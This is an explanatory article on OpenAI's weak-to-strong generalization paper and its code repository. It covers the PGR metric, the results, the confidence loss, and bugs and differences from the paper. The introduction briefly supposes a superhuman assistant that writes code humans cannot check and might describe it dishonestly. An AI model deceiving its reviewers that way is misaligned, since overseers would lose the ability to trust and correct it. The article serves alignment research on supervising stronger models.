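# OpenAI's weak-to-strong codebase for weak-to-strong generalization experiments

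## The December 2023 paper and the release of the code

OpenAI released the Python repository openai/weak-to-strong on GitHub in December 2023 to accompany *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). Anyone can use the code to run a small version of the paper's central experiment, in which a small language model is trained on a task, a larger model is trained on the small model's predictions, and the researcher measures how far the larger model surpasses the small one. The paper was the first from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had formed in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people.

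### Supervising a more capable model

In 2023 companies steered their language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues were concerned with the case where people can't, and are therefore weak supervisors of the model. In their example, an assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code, and a human reviewer can't reliably judge whether the code follows the instructions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant describes it honestly.

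Nobody had a superhuman system to experiment on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk given a few days before the paper came out, Burns (2023) divided most earlier alignment research into theoretical work, which addressed the future problem but lacked experiments to correct it, and empirical work on current models, which had experiments but mostly left the future problem aside. The paper tries to study the future problem through experiments, using a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. The supervisor is still weaker than the model it supervises, but the researchers know the right answers and can check the results.

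Training pushes the large model to reproduce the small model's predictions, including its mistakes, so it could easily end up no better than its supervisor. But the large model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. If it can already do the task in some sense, the labels only need to indicate which task is wanted, and flawed labels might do that well enough. Researchers call this eliciting a capability, as opposed to teaching one. Burns told his audience that he had conflicting intuitions about which effect would be stronger.

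### Three training runs and one score

An experiment starts with a task with known correct answers (the ground truth) and two pretrained models, one small and one large. The researchers fine-tune the small model, training it further on the task's ground truth, to produce the weak supervisor. They then run the weak supervisor on examples it did not see in training and keep its predictions, called weak labels.

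Next they fine-tune the large model on the weak labels alone to produce the strong student. Finally they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on ground truth. Its performance, the strong ceiling, shows what the large model can do on the task with proper supervision.

The score that ties the runs together is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

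In an invented example, the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the strong student 70% and the strong ceiling 85%. The student has closed 10 points of the 25-point gap, so PGR is 10/25 = 0.4, or 40%. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, one that reached the ceiling would score 1, and one that fell to 55% would score −0.2. PGR doesn't show how wide the gap is. With a supervisor at 80%, a ceiling at 82% and a student at 80.8%, PGR is also 0.4, but the student has gained less than one point, which could be chance on a small test set.

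At the OpenAI Forum talk *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a listener asked whether more weak labels could push PGR above 1. Burns and Izmailov (2024) answered that values above 1 do occur in practice, but usually because of random noise. More data can even lower PGR, since with unlimited weak labels and perfect optimisation, the student would reproduce its supervisor exactly and PGR would be zero.

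### The results

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on three kinds of task, with models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The language tasks used 22 datasets, covering areas such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to produce the best move. In reward modelling for ChatGPT, it had to predict which of two answers a human labeller preferred.

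Plain fine-tuning on weak labels, which the paper calls naive, produced students better than their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a "GPT-2-level" supervisor typically recovered about half the gap, and PGR rose with the size of both models. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% with a supervisor not far below the student. For a given supervisor, larger chess students recovered less of the gap, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

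Results were worst for reward modelling, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when the two models were close in size. This result is arguably the most relevant, since the reward model is the part of RLHF that represents human judgement. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its existing form would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

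The researchers also tried to improve on naive training by adding an auxiliary confidence loss, a term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper's introduction gives the same 80% for a GPT-2-level supervisor but puts the naive figure at about half, so the two passages report different improvements. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than naive training. Burns and Izmailov counted negative results on two or three of the 22 datasets, and the method did not help with reward modelling.

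In chess, the team used bootstrapping, in which the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises the next, and so on. With this method, accuracy kept improving with student size. In reward modelling, the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points of PGR. No method worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues presented them as proofs of concept, not as methods to deploy.

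### "GPT-2-level" does not mean GPT-2

In the paper, "GPT-2-level" describes roughly how capable a model is. The researchers did not use the GPT-2 model that OpenAI had released years earlier to supervise GPT-4, a distinction that is easy to miss and matters for anyone using the code. A footnote explains that all the models in the paper belong to one series, built like GPT-4 and pretrained on the same data, and that this series does not include GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or the public GPT-2.

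The researchers Burns and Izmailov themselves dropped the suffix in their 2024 talk, describing "GPT-2 supervising GPT-4", with accuracy on ground truth of about 62% for GPT-2 and 90% for GPT-4. A Chinese walkthrough of the code, zenRRan (2023), *OpenAI开源"weak-to-strong"方法代码框架!我们带你一探究竟*, links to coverage with a similar headline, which says that GPT-2 can supervise GPT-4.

OpenAI never released the small models of that series, and the reward-modelling data was also proprietary, so outsiders could not rerun the original experiments. The paper lists the 22 language datasets by name, but in the plots of individual datasets it replaces the names with numbers in a random order, citing confidentiality. This makes it hard to compare an outside result on one dataset with OpenAI's curve for it. OpenAI instead published a re-implementation of the method for openly available models, namely the Qwen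 models of the Chinese company Alibaba and the GPT-2 family, so "gpt2" in the code refers to the actual GPT-2.

### Two ways the results could look too good

Burns and colleagues name two ways their setup differs from the problem they care about, both of which could make the results too optimistic.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision" calls one difference between its experiments and the future problem of humans supervising stronger models "imitation saliency". A future model trained on a vast amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the errors. If it is then trained on human labels, it could easily fit them by predicting what the human would answer. Large models in 2023 had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small models. The experiments suggest that this matters,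 because larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although the training objective pushed them all towards agreement. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the student's difficulty in copying its supervisor, and that difficulty might disappear when the supervisor is human.

The students still copied their supervisors' mistakes to some extent. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted those mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its point of highest accuracy would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. Finding that point requires the correct answers, so the result helps diagnose the problem but isn't a usable training method.

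The other difference is pretraining leakage. Many of the test tasks, or similar ones, probably appeared in the pretraining text; the paper's example is the science questions in the SciQ dataset. The large models had therefore already seen people perform these tasks well, and the weak labels only had to bring out what they had learned. Human writing would contain no such examples of superhuman abilities. A model might acquire those abilities less directly, and they could be harder to elicit.

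The paper's own comparison with prompting gives this worry some support. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, which suggests that the relevant knowledge was not very hard to elicit. A listener at Burns's talk raised a related point, asking whether ignoring the weak labels altogether would work better. Burns replied that prompting without examples was competitive for the very largest models but clearly not for smaller ones. The team did find a gain in one experiment, with the image model AlexNet as supervisor, where the student had never seen classification labels in pretraining. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the language result depends on it.

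Someone in the same audience also asked about a more fundamental problem than either disanalogy. The experiment uses ground truth to check whether the student has generalised as intended. With a superhuman model there would be no ground truth, so neither the strong ceiling nor PGR could be measured. Burns agreed that the problem was important and suggested checking whether the training labels allow several quite different ways of generalising, in which case one should distrust the result. He left most of the work for future research.

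### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published the paper and the code on 14 December 2023. In its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI said it was releasing the code "to make it easy to get started" with such experiments. Burns had already told machine-learning researchers that the work needed neither a huge amount of compute nor a background in alignment. OpenAI also launched a $10 million grants programme for research on superhuman AI alignment at the same time. The paper was later peer-reviewed, and Burns and colleagues published it in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024.

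The README, the repository's introductory page, credits the code to Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and, for the part on image models, Pavel Izmailov. All five also co-wrote the paper. OpenAI released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell it free of charge if they keep the copyright notice. The licence excludes any warranty.

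In the first version of the README, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, Ecoffet, Joglekar and colleagues warn at the start that the codebase "is not well tested" and does not use exactly the paper's settings. In their experience it gives qualitatively similar results, but only "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so they are advising users to repeat each experiment with different seeds rather than trust a single result. They also said they might change the code significantly within a week.

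The first version had one main script, train_weak_to_strong.py, which ran a complete experiment on one pair of models. zenRRan reproduces the relevant lines. The script trains the weak supervisor on half of the training data and has it label the other half. It then trains the strong model on that other half twice, once with the correct labels to produce the strong ceiling and once with the weak labels to produce the strong student. The model list already ran from GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which had a comment beside it saying that users would probably need many GPUs.

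OpenAI later replaced this script with two others. A user gives sweep.py a list of models, and it calls train_simple.py once for each training run. Listing gpt2 and gpt2-medium produces five runs. Two train the models on ground truth, and the other three train gpt2 on labels from gpt2, gpt2-medium on labels from gpt2, and gpt2-medium on labels from gpt2-medium. In the revised README of OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the developers say that the old script was less usable and that the new arrangement avoids duplicate training, because the same ground-truth model can be the supervisor in one pair and the ceiling in another. They kept the old script in the repository and moved its instructions to the end of the README. They also kept the warning about testing but removed the sentence about changes in the coming week.

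The main script changed some time after 18 December 2023, when zenRRan still described train_weak_to_strong.py as the main file. Older copies continued to circulate. One of them, rokosbasilisk (2024), *weak-to-strong-expts*, contains files from 14 and 16 December 2023 and still used the old script as its entry point in April 2024. A result described as "from OpenAI's code" can therefore come from either version.

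## What the code does, from dataset to score

The code for the language experiments in OpenAI's repository is a few short files. The scripts sweep.py and train_simple.py use a small package with separate files for the datasets, the model, the loss functions, training and evaluation, and a notebook plots the results. The image experiment is in its own folder and shares no code with the rest.

### Turning five datasets into yes-or-no questions

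The file datasets.py handles five public datasets and converts every example into text with the label 1 or 0. The default is SciQ, a set of science questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. For each question, the code has a 50% chance of attaching the correct answer and the label 1. Otherwise it attaches a randomly chosen wrong answer and the label 0. The model receives the question with that single answer and has to judge whether the answer is right, so guessing scores about 50%. The code leaves out SciQ's supporting passages, so the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining, which suits an experiment about eliciting existing knowledge.

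CosmosQA asks questions about short passages and offers four possible answers to each. The code processes it in almost the same way, with the passage included. When the correct answer is "None of the above choices", the code always attaches a wrong answer, so the dataset has slightly more 0s than 1s.

Anthropic HH consists of pairs of conversations with an AI assistant, and a person has marked one conversation in each pair as better. The coin flip picks one of the two, and the model has to tell whether it was preferred or rejected without seeing the other. This is hard because a rejected conversation can still be good. The remaining two datasets need no coin flip because they already have two classes. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Amazon Polarity consists of product reviews that are either positive or negative.

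### Producing the weak labels

By default, train_simple.py takes up to 20,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. *SciQ* has only 11,679 training and 1,000 test questions, according to its Hugging Face page, so the script prints a warning and uses them all. It then splits the training questions at random into two halves of about 5,840.

The script loads a pretrained language model and adds a new layer with two outputs, "no" and "yes", applied at the end of the text. In a ground-truth run, it trains this model on the first half of the training data with the correct labels. By default, it uses the cross-entropy loss and makes two passes through the data (epochs) in batches of 32 examples, or about 365 updates for SciQ. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, starts at 0.00005 for the two smallest models and 0.00001 for the others. A comment in the code describes these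 values as "not particularly tuned".

After training, the script measures the model's accuracy on the test questions and then runs the model on the second half of the training data. It saves the two probabilities for each example as weak labels. If the model gives a 70% chance that an answer is right, the weak label is (0.3, 0.7). The ground truth has the same form, (0, 1) for a correct answer and (1, 0) for a wrong one, so the same training code works for both. To train a student, the user runs train_simple.py again with the name of the weak model, and the script loads the saved labels in place of the original data. The saved file also contains the correct answers, but training ignores them.

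In the older script, the strong ceiling and the strong student train on the same half of the training data, so only their labels differ. In train_simple.py, the ceiling comes from an ordinary ground-truth run, which trains on the first half, while the student trains on the second. The halves are random, so neither model has a systematic advantage, but using different halves adds some noise to the comparison.

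The newer script also finds the weak labels by building a folder name from the settings, such as the number of examples, the learning rate and the seed, so a student run fails if the supervisor ran with different settings. The script always looks for a supervisor trained with cross-entropy, so users have to complete a cross-entropy sweep before trying the confidence loss.

### How sweep.py schedules the runs

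The command `python sweep.py --model_sizes=gpt2,gpt2-medium` starts the five runs described earlier, beginning with the two ground-truth runs because they produce the weak labels the students need. Each model can supervise itself and any model after it in the list, so the list should go from weakest to strongest. The runs in which a model supervises itself are useful as controls because they show the effect of training on weak labels when the student is no larger than its supervisor.

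The code supports eight models: gpt2, gpt2-medium, gpt2-large, gpt2-xl, and the Qwen models with 1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The plotting notebook lists all but the largest. A sweep over those seven takes 7 ground-truth runs and 28 student runs, 35 in total, for one dataset, loss and seed.

### Why one small run says little

One user's run of the two-model command on SciQ gave these accuracies:

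| Model | Labels from | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt2 | ground truth | 0.650 |
| gpt2-medium | ground truth | 0.699 |
| gpt2 | gpt2 | 0.652 |
| gpt2-medium | gpt2 | 0.655 |
| gpt2-medium | gpt2-medium | 0.689 |

With gpt2 as supervisor and gpt2-medium as student, PGR is (0.655 − 0.650) / (0.699 − 0.650) = 0.005 / 0.049, or about 10%. On a test of 1,000 questions, that means the student answered five more correctly than its supervisor, out of a gap of 49.

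A difference of five questions is well within chance. An accuracy p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 0.015, or 15 questions. If the student had answered 15 more questions correctly, PGR would have been 41%, and with 15 fewer it would have been −20%. The supervisor's and ceiling's scores have similar errors. Because all the models answer the same test questions, some of the error cancels out when we compare them, but not enough to change the conclusion. For example, if exactly one of two models was right on 200 of the questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 14 questions. The control run supports this conclusion, since gpt2 trained on its own labels scored 0.652, only three questions behind the larger student.

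The evaluation code prints the standard error next to each accuracy, but the summary file that the notebook reads contains only the accuracy. The older script's results are even noisier because it tests on 200 examples by default, which gives a standard error of more than three points at this level of accuracy. The sample command in the README uses 100.

This is why the developers recommend large differences in model size and several seeds. If the ceiling were 20 points above the supervisor instead of 4.9, an error of 1.5 points in the student's accuracy would change PGR by about 8 percentage points instead of 31. Averaging over several seeds removes some of the remaining noise. The seed affects only the data, because the new output layer always starts at zero and the script turns off dropout, which would otherwise randomly disable parts of the network during training. A new seed changes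 which questions go into which half, their order, and the coin flips, including those for the test questions. Nine seeds would at best cut the standard error to a third, and the gain is probably smaller because the 1,000 underlying test questions stay the same.

### From accuracies to a median PGR

Plotting.ipynb collects the results of all runs and draws one graph per dataset, with the student model's ceiling accuracy on the horizontal axis and the accuracy it reached on the vertical axis. Each supervisor has its own line. The repository includes example plots for all five datasets.

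The notebook also calculates PGR. It first averages each model's ground-truth accuracy over all seeds, and uses these averages as the weak and ceiling accuracies for every student run. The older notebook used the accuracies from each individual run. The notebook then takes the median PGR for each loss. With only two models in the sweep and one seed, each loss has only one PGR.

The PGR calculation leaves out models that supervised themselves, as well as pairs where the weak model did at least as well on ground truth as the strong one. Without the second exclusion, a student that did worse than both its supervisor and the ceiling could get a high PGR. For example, if the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling 68% and the student 66%, PGR is (66 − 70) / (68 − 70) = 2, or 200%.

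The rule doesn't remove pairs with a very small positive gap. With a supervisor at 70%, a ceiling at 70.2% and a student at 71%, PGR is 500%. The median keeps a few such values from dominating the result, as they would with a mean. But it also gives the same weight to gpt2 supervising gpt2-medium as to gpt2 supervising Qwen-14B, although the second pair is usually more informative about weak-to-strong generalization. The notebook's figure is therefore best reported alongside the accuracies of the individual pairs.

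### The image experiment

The vision folder contains the code for the paper's experiment with AlexNet. The task is to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, is the weak supervisor. The students are two DINO models, which learned to represent images without labels. One uses the ResNet-50 architecture and the other uses ViT-B/8, a vision transformer.

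The script runs AlexNet on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and saves its probabilities for all 1,000 categories. It passes the same images through the DINO model once and stores the activations. It then uses 40,000 of the images to train two linear probes, each a single layer on top of the fixed activations. The first is trained on AlexNet's labels, and the second is trained on the correct labels to get the ceiling. The other 10,000 images are the test set. Training takes much less compute than fine-tuning because the DINO model never changes.

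AlexNet is right on 56.6% of the images in both the README and the paper, but the other figures differ:

| Student model | Reported in | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | README | 61.9% | 64.5% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | paper | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | README | 66.6% | 74.0% | 57% |
| ViT-B/8 | paper | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

In both the paper and the released code, the student clearly surpasses AlexNet and recovers roughly half the gap. The released code gives better results, especially for ViT-B/8, where the student scores 2.4 points higher than in the paper and the ceiling is 0.9 points lower.

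The README warns that results may vary because of randomness, but with 10,000 test images the standard error is only about half a point, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain a difference of 2.4 points. The training settings may also differ. The code trains the probe in batches of 100 and gradually lowers the learning rate, while the paper gives a batch size of 128 and doesn't mention lowering the rate. The README's batch-size option applies only to the earlier step of collecting AlexNet's labels and DINO's activations. OpenAI has not said which figures to prefer, so a replication should state which ones it uses for comparison.

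### Running the code today

The language scripts need a GPU that supports Nvidia's CUDA software. When train_simple.py starts, it checks the memory of the first GPU and stops with an error if there is no GPU. One card with 48 GB of memory was enough for the five-run example. The user who ran it recommended at least 60 GB of disk space because every run saves a full copy of its model.

Memory is the main constraint. The code passes examples through the model in small groups but calculates one loss for the whole batch of 32, so it has to keep the intermediate results for all 32 until it calculates that loss. For gpt2-xl and larger models, it saves memory by recalculating some of these results when needed, which takes longer. The code requires more than one GPU for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters or more, and the developers estimate that the 72-billion-parameter model needs about 60 GB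 on each of eight GPUs. For the image experiment, users have to download the ImageNet files themselves.

The command `pip install .` installs the Python libraries, for which the repository specifies version ranges. Transformers, the Hugging Face library that loads the models, must be version 4.36 or later but below 5. PyTorch can be any 2.x version from 2.1 on, and NumPy any 1.x version from 1.24 on. The project file permits Python 3.7, but the code uses notation that requires Python 3.9 or later.

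Even within these ranges, a newer version of Transformers can make the code crash when it tries to save the first trained model. This is probably because model.py stores the main part of the language model under two names, so the same numbers appear twice in the list of things to save. Newer versions of Transformers save models in the safetensors format, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* explains that this format does not support such shared data, partly because some other machine-learning frameworks can't handle it. In a Hugging Face forum thread about a different model, *RuntimeError When Saving Phi 3.5 Vision Due to Shared Tensors*, the suggested fix in the error message is to switch to the older format.

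The same change works here. In weak_to_strong/train.py, around line 272, the user replaces `save_pretrained(save_path)` with `save_pretrained(save_path, safe_serialization=False)`.

The fix requires version 4 of Transformers. Hugging Face's *release notes* (2026) date version 5 to 26 January 2026, and *The Breaking Change* (2026), a blog post about another project with the same problem, explains that version 5 no longer accepts the `safe_serialization` option. The repository's version ranges keep users on version 4 unless they install the newest Transformers by hand.

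Repeating a sweep or adding a model to it can overwrite earlier results with meaningless ones, without an error message. If train.py finds a finished run in the results folder, it skips the training and reads the saved model from disk, but it never copies the saved weights into the model it evaluates. That model still has an untrained output layer, so it gives every example a 50% probability and scores about as well as guessing. The script then saves this accuracy and the resulting weak labels over the earlier ones. Setting `--force_retrain=True`, or choosing a new folder with `--sweep_subfolder`, avoids the problem but requires training the models again.

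## The confidence loss in the code and other differences from the paper

The auxiliary confidence loss is in the repository under the name "logconf". In the paper, it raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap between models. The released loss and the training code around it differ in a few details from those in the paper.

### How the loss lets a student disagree

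With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the weak label is the target, and each update moves the student's prediction towards it. The confidence loss changes the target. In the formula that Burns and colleagues give in their appendix, it is a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded prediction

The loss is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and this target. The weight α controls how much the student's own rounded prediction counts in the target, and α = 0 gives the ordinary loss. For each batch, the researchers choose the rounding threshold that puts half of the examples on each side, instead of using a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The lower half of the student's probabilities therefore becomes 0, even if they are all above 0.5.

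Here is a batch of four examples with α = 0.5. All the numbers are probabilities of "yes":

| Weak label | Student's prediction | Rounded prediction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

The two models disagree about the middle examples. Ordinary training would pull the student from 0.3 up towards 0.6, and from 0.7 down towards 0.4. With the confidence loss, both targets give the same class as the student's predictions. Here they happen to equal those predictions, so these two examples don't change the student. On the first and last examples, where the models agree, the student becomes more confident than the weak labels alone would make it.

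When α is 0.5, the target is always on the same side of 0.5 as the student's rounded prediction, however confident the supervisor is, but the weak label still affects training. If the supervisor gives 0.9 and the student 0.3, and the student's prediction rounds to 0, the target is 0.45. Training towards that target raises the student's prediction, and in a later batch its prediction for similar examples may end up above the threshold. A supervisor that is confidently and consistently right can therefore still change the student's predictions, while hesitant or inconsistent labels have less effect.

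This only helps if the student's own predictions are worth reinforcing, which they aren't at the start, before the student has learned what the task is. The researchers therefore began with α at 0 and raised it steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Consistent with this account of the loss, students trained with it copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, they agreed with the ground truth more often than with the supervisor whose labels they had trained on.

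The moving threshold guards against reinforcing a student's overall bias towards "yes", which a fixed cut-off would do on every example. Burns and colleagues found that it made little difference for most datasets and model pairs, but a large difference for a few. The threshold requires a task with only a few possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to text generation.

### What loss.py does differently

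For the first 10% of training, the code sets the weight to 0.5 times the fraction of training completed, so the weight climbs only to 0.05 before jumping to 0.5. In a default SciQ run of about 365 updates, the jump comes after roughly 37. A division seems to be missing, since dividing the fraction completed by the 10% warm-up would make the weight climb steadily to 0.5.

At a weight of 0.05, the student's prediction can move the target across 0.5 only if the weak label is between about 0.47 and 0.53, so the first tenth of training is almost the same as ordinary training. At the 10% mark, the paper's schedule would have reached 0.25 for most students, half the weight the code uses from then on. It's hard to predict whether this helps or hurts. The student gets more time to learn the task before its own predictions have much weight, but it may also learn more of the supervisor's mistakes, especially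 as the learning rate is highest at the start. To match the paper's schedule, a user can replace `else step_frac` with `else step_frac / self.warmup_frac` in the logconf function and set `warmup_frac` to 0.2.

The threshold is also different. The code averages the weak labels in the batch and sets the threshold so that this share of the student's predictions rounds to "yes". If the average is 0.6, about 19 predictions in a batch of 32 become "yes". In the four-example batch above, the average is 0.5, so the code would produce the same targets as the paper once its weight reaches 0.5. The paper recommends this kind of adjustment for datasets with unbalanced classes, and it suits the code, which doesn't balance them. But a supervisor biased towards "yes" also biases the threshold.

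The threshold depends on the whole batch, so logconf needs the memory-intensive training loop described earlier. Cross-entropy is an average over examples, so a program could process them one at a time, add up the gradients and get the same update with less memory. The training loop treats all losses alike, however, so cross-entropy runs use the extra memory too. A rewrite of the loop to save memory should exclude logconf, because each GPU processes one example at a time by default, and in a batch of one the code would round every prediction to "no".

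### The product loss

The third loss in the code, "product", multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the second example above, "yes" gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and "no" gets 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which makes the target for "yes" 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39. That target favours "no", as the student does, but it is higher than the student's prediction of 0.3. The product loss always pushes the student towards the answer the supervisor favours, though more gently when the student is confident of the opposite, whereas the confidence loss can leave the student where it is or push it further from the supervisor's answer.

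In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that the product loss consistently beat ordinary training but did much worse than the confidence loss. The product loss needs no threshold and treats each example separately, so they thought it might be adaptable to text generation.

The paper also lists methods that the code leaves out, most of which brought no improvement. One that may be worth trying with GPT-2 supervisors is keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor is most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. In the SciQ run described earlier, gpt2 scored 65%, and the saved weak labels contain the probabilities needed for this filter.

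### Other changes to the language experiments

Only three of the code's five datasets (SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA) are among the paper's 22. The other two, Amazon Polarity and Anthropic HH, are additions. The paper's main figures are medians over all 22 datasets, and results varied a lot between datasets, so a median over five is a much less reliable measure of how well a method works in general.

The code also prepares the datasets more simply. The researchers turned each multiple-choice question into several examples, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, while the code makes one example per question. They also removed examples from the larger class if it made up more than 55% of a dataset, and tested on balanced data. The code does neither. BoolQ has noticeably more "yes" than "no" answers, so a model can score above 50% without reading the passage, which can make a weak supervisor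 look better than it is.

Early stopping is probably the most important omission. On the language tasks, the researchers stopped training according to how well the student matched the weak labels on held-out examples. The code always completes both epochs, which gives the student more time to fit its supervisor's mistakes. The paper's figures imply that stopping according to the weak labels raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, a third of the gain from stopping at the best point according to the ground truth. When the gap between the models was large, the confidence loss also reduced this overfitting, so leaving out early stopping may make ordinary training look worse by comparison. Setting `--eval_every=50` makes the code record test accuracy every 50 updates, which would show whether a student peaks early, but it doesn't stop the run.

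The code also initializes the new output layer differently. A language model's original output layer has a set of weights for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. For the paper, the researchers copied the weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so their classifiers started from the model's existing associations with those symbols. In the code, the new layer's weights start at zero, so every first prediction is 50%. The first update changes only this layer, because no training signal can pass through zero weights to the rest of the model. The difference is probably small after a few hundred updates, but it could matter in very short runs.

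The researchers split the training data so that examples with the same question or passage stayed in the same half, but the code splits it at random. In CosmosQA, several questions can share a passage, so the supervisor may label examples about passages it was trained on with correct answers. Its weak labels could then be more accurate than its test accuracy suggests, which would inflate the student's results. SciQ mostly avoids this problem because each question appears once.

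sweep.py trains the ceiling and the student on different halves of the data, which adds noise that the older script avoids. The README's sample command for the older script sets `--loss`, but the script's option is `--transfer_loss`.

The code has a `--linear_probe` option that trains only the new output layer. In the paper, the researchers found that linear probes gave qualitatively similar results to full fine-tuning and were useful for testing ideas quickly. They trained the probes for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001. The code keeps its fine-tuning defaults of two epochs and a learning rate 20 to 100 times smaller, so a probe is probably undertrained by default. Training for more epochs is slow because the code reruns the full language model in every epoch, whereas the image experiment stores the model's activations and reuses them.

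The notebook doesn't measure how often the student agrees with its supervisor, particularly when the supervisor is wrong, as the paper does. This is easy to add because the code saves each model's test predictions in results.pkl, and a user can compare the files from two runs. The comparison would show whether a gain from logconf comes from copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as it did in the paper.

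### Faults in the source

Running the confidence loss with `python sweep.py --model_sizes=gpt2,gpt2-medium --loss=logconf` and a new results folder completes the two ground-truth runs, then crashes on the first student run because the cross-entropy sweep has to be run first. The README doesn't mention this requirement.

Running the logconf sweep after a cross-entropy sweep works, but it creates a less obvious problem. It trains a second set of ground-truth models with the confidence loss, and the plotting notebook averages their accuracies with those of the first set. These averages serve as the weak and ceiling accuracies for every PGR, including the ones for cross-entropy. The confidence loss is a poor fit for correct labels. When the student is wrong, a weight of 0.5 puts the target at exactly 50% instead of at the right answer. The second set of models may therefore do worse and distort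 the scores. Training the logconf students directly avoids this and saves time:

`python train_simple.py --model_size=gpt2-medium --weak_model_size=gpt2 --loss=logconf`

The largest Qwen model has a similar problem. Its default optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into updates) differs from the one the other seven models use. When the Qwen model is the student, the script looks for a supervisor trained with the same optimiser and doesn't find one. Adding `--optim=adafactor` to the whole sweep makes the settings match.

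Another fault affects what the model reads. The classifier is supposed to make its prediction at the last token of the text, because only that token can take in the whole text. Each token in GPT-2 can attend only to the tokens before it, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation explains. The code adds zeros to the shorter texts in a group to make them all equally long, then finds the end of each text by counting the token numbers that aren't zero.

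The count is wrong if a text contains a real token with ID 0, and in GPT-2 that token appears to be the exclamation mark. *TokenizationExamples* (2026), a set of worked examples, shows that GPT-4's tokenizer turns the final "!" of a sentence into 0. If GPT-2's tokenizer does the same, each such token makes the classifier read the text one token too early, so a text with three of them loses its last three tokens.

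Exclamation marks should be rare in SciQ, but a single one in the question could hide part or all of the answer, because the answer comes at the end. Product reviews contain many more, but losing the last few words of a review usually matters less. In Anthropic HH, the text ends with the assistant's final reply, where the preferred and rejected versions are likely to differ. The fault affects supervisors, students and ceilings alike, so it probably lowers all their accuracies rather than favouring one. Running `tokenizer.encode("!")` shows whether a given model is affected, and recording each text's length before adding the zeros fixes the problem.

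### The limit of scale

Even without these faults, small models are a poor test of the confidence loss. In the paper, it helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was very large, and it slightly hurt small students. The GPT-2 family spans only a roughly twelvefold range, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. If logconf doesn't improve performance in a GPT-2 sweep, or slightly reduces it, that is about what you would expect from the paper's results.

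The Qwen models widen the range considerably. Qwen-14B has over 100 times as many parameters as gpt2, and Qwen-72B has nearly 600 times as many. The difference in compute is even larger, because Alibaba trained the Qwen models on far more text. But unlike the paper's models, gpt2 and the Qwen models come from different companies and were trained on different text, and a high PGR could partly reflect those differences. Using only Qwen models reduces this problem but limits the range to a factor of 40. With another pair of open models, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found possible signs of a consistent benefit from the confidence loss.

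Low numerical precision may also limit the Qwen models. On GPUs that support it, the code stores their weights in bfloat16, a format with only two to three significant digits, and keeps no higher-precision copy. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a typical update at the default learning rate, around 0.00001, is lost to rounding. Smaller weights can still change, but both the student and the ceiling may learn less than they would with full precision.

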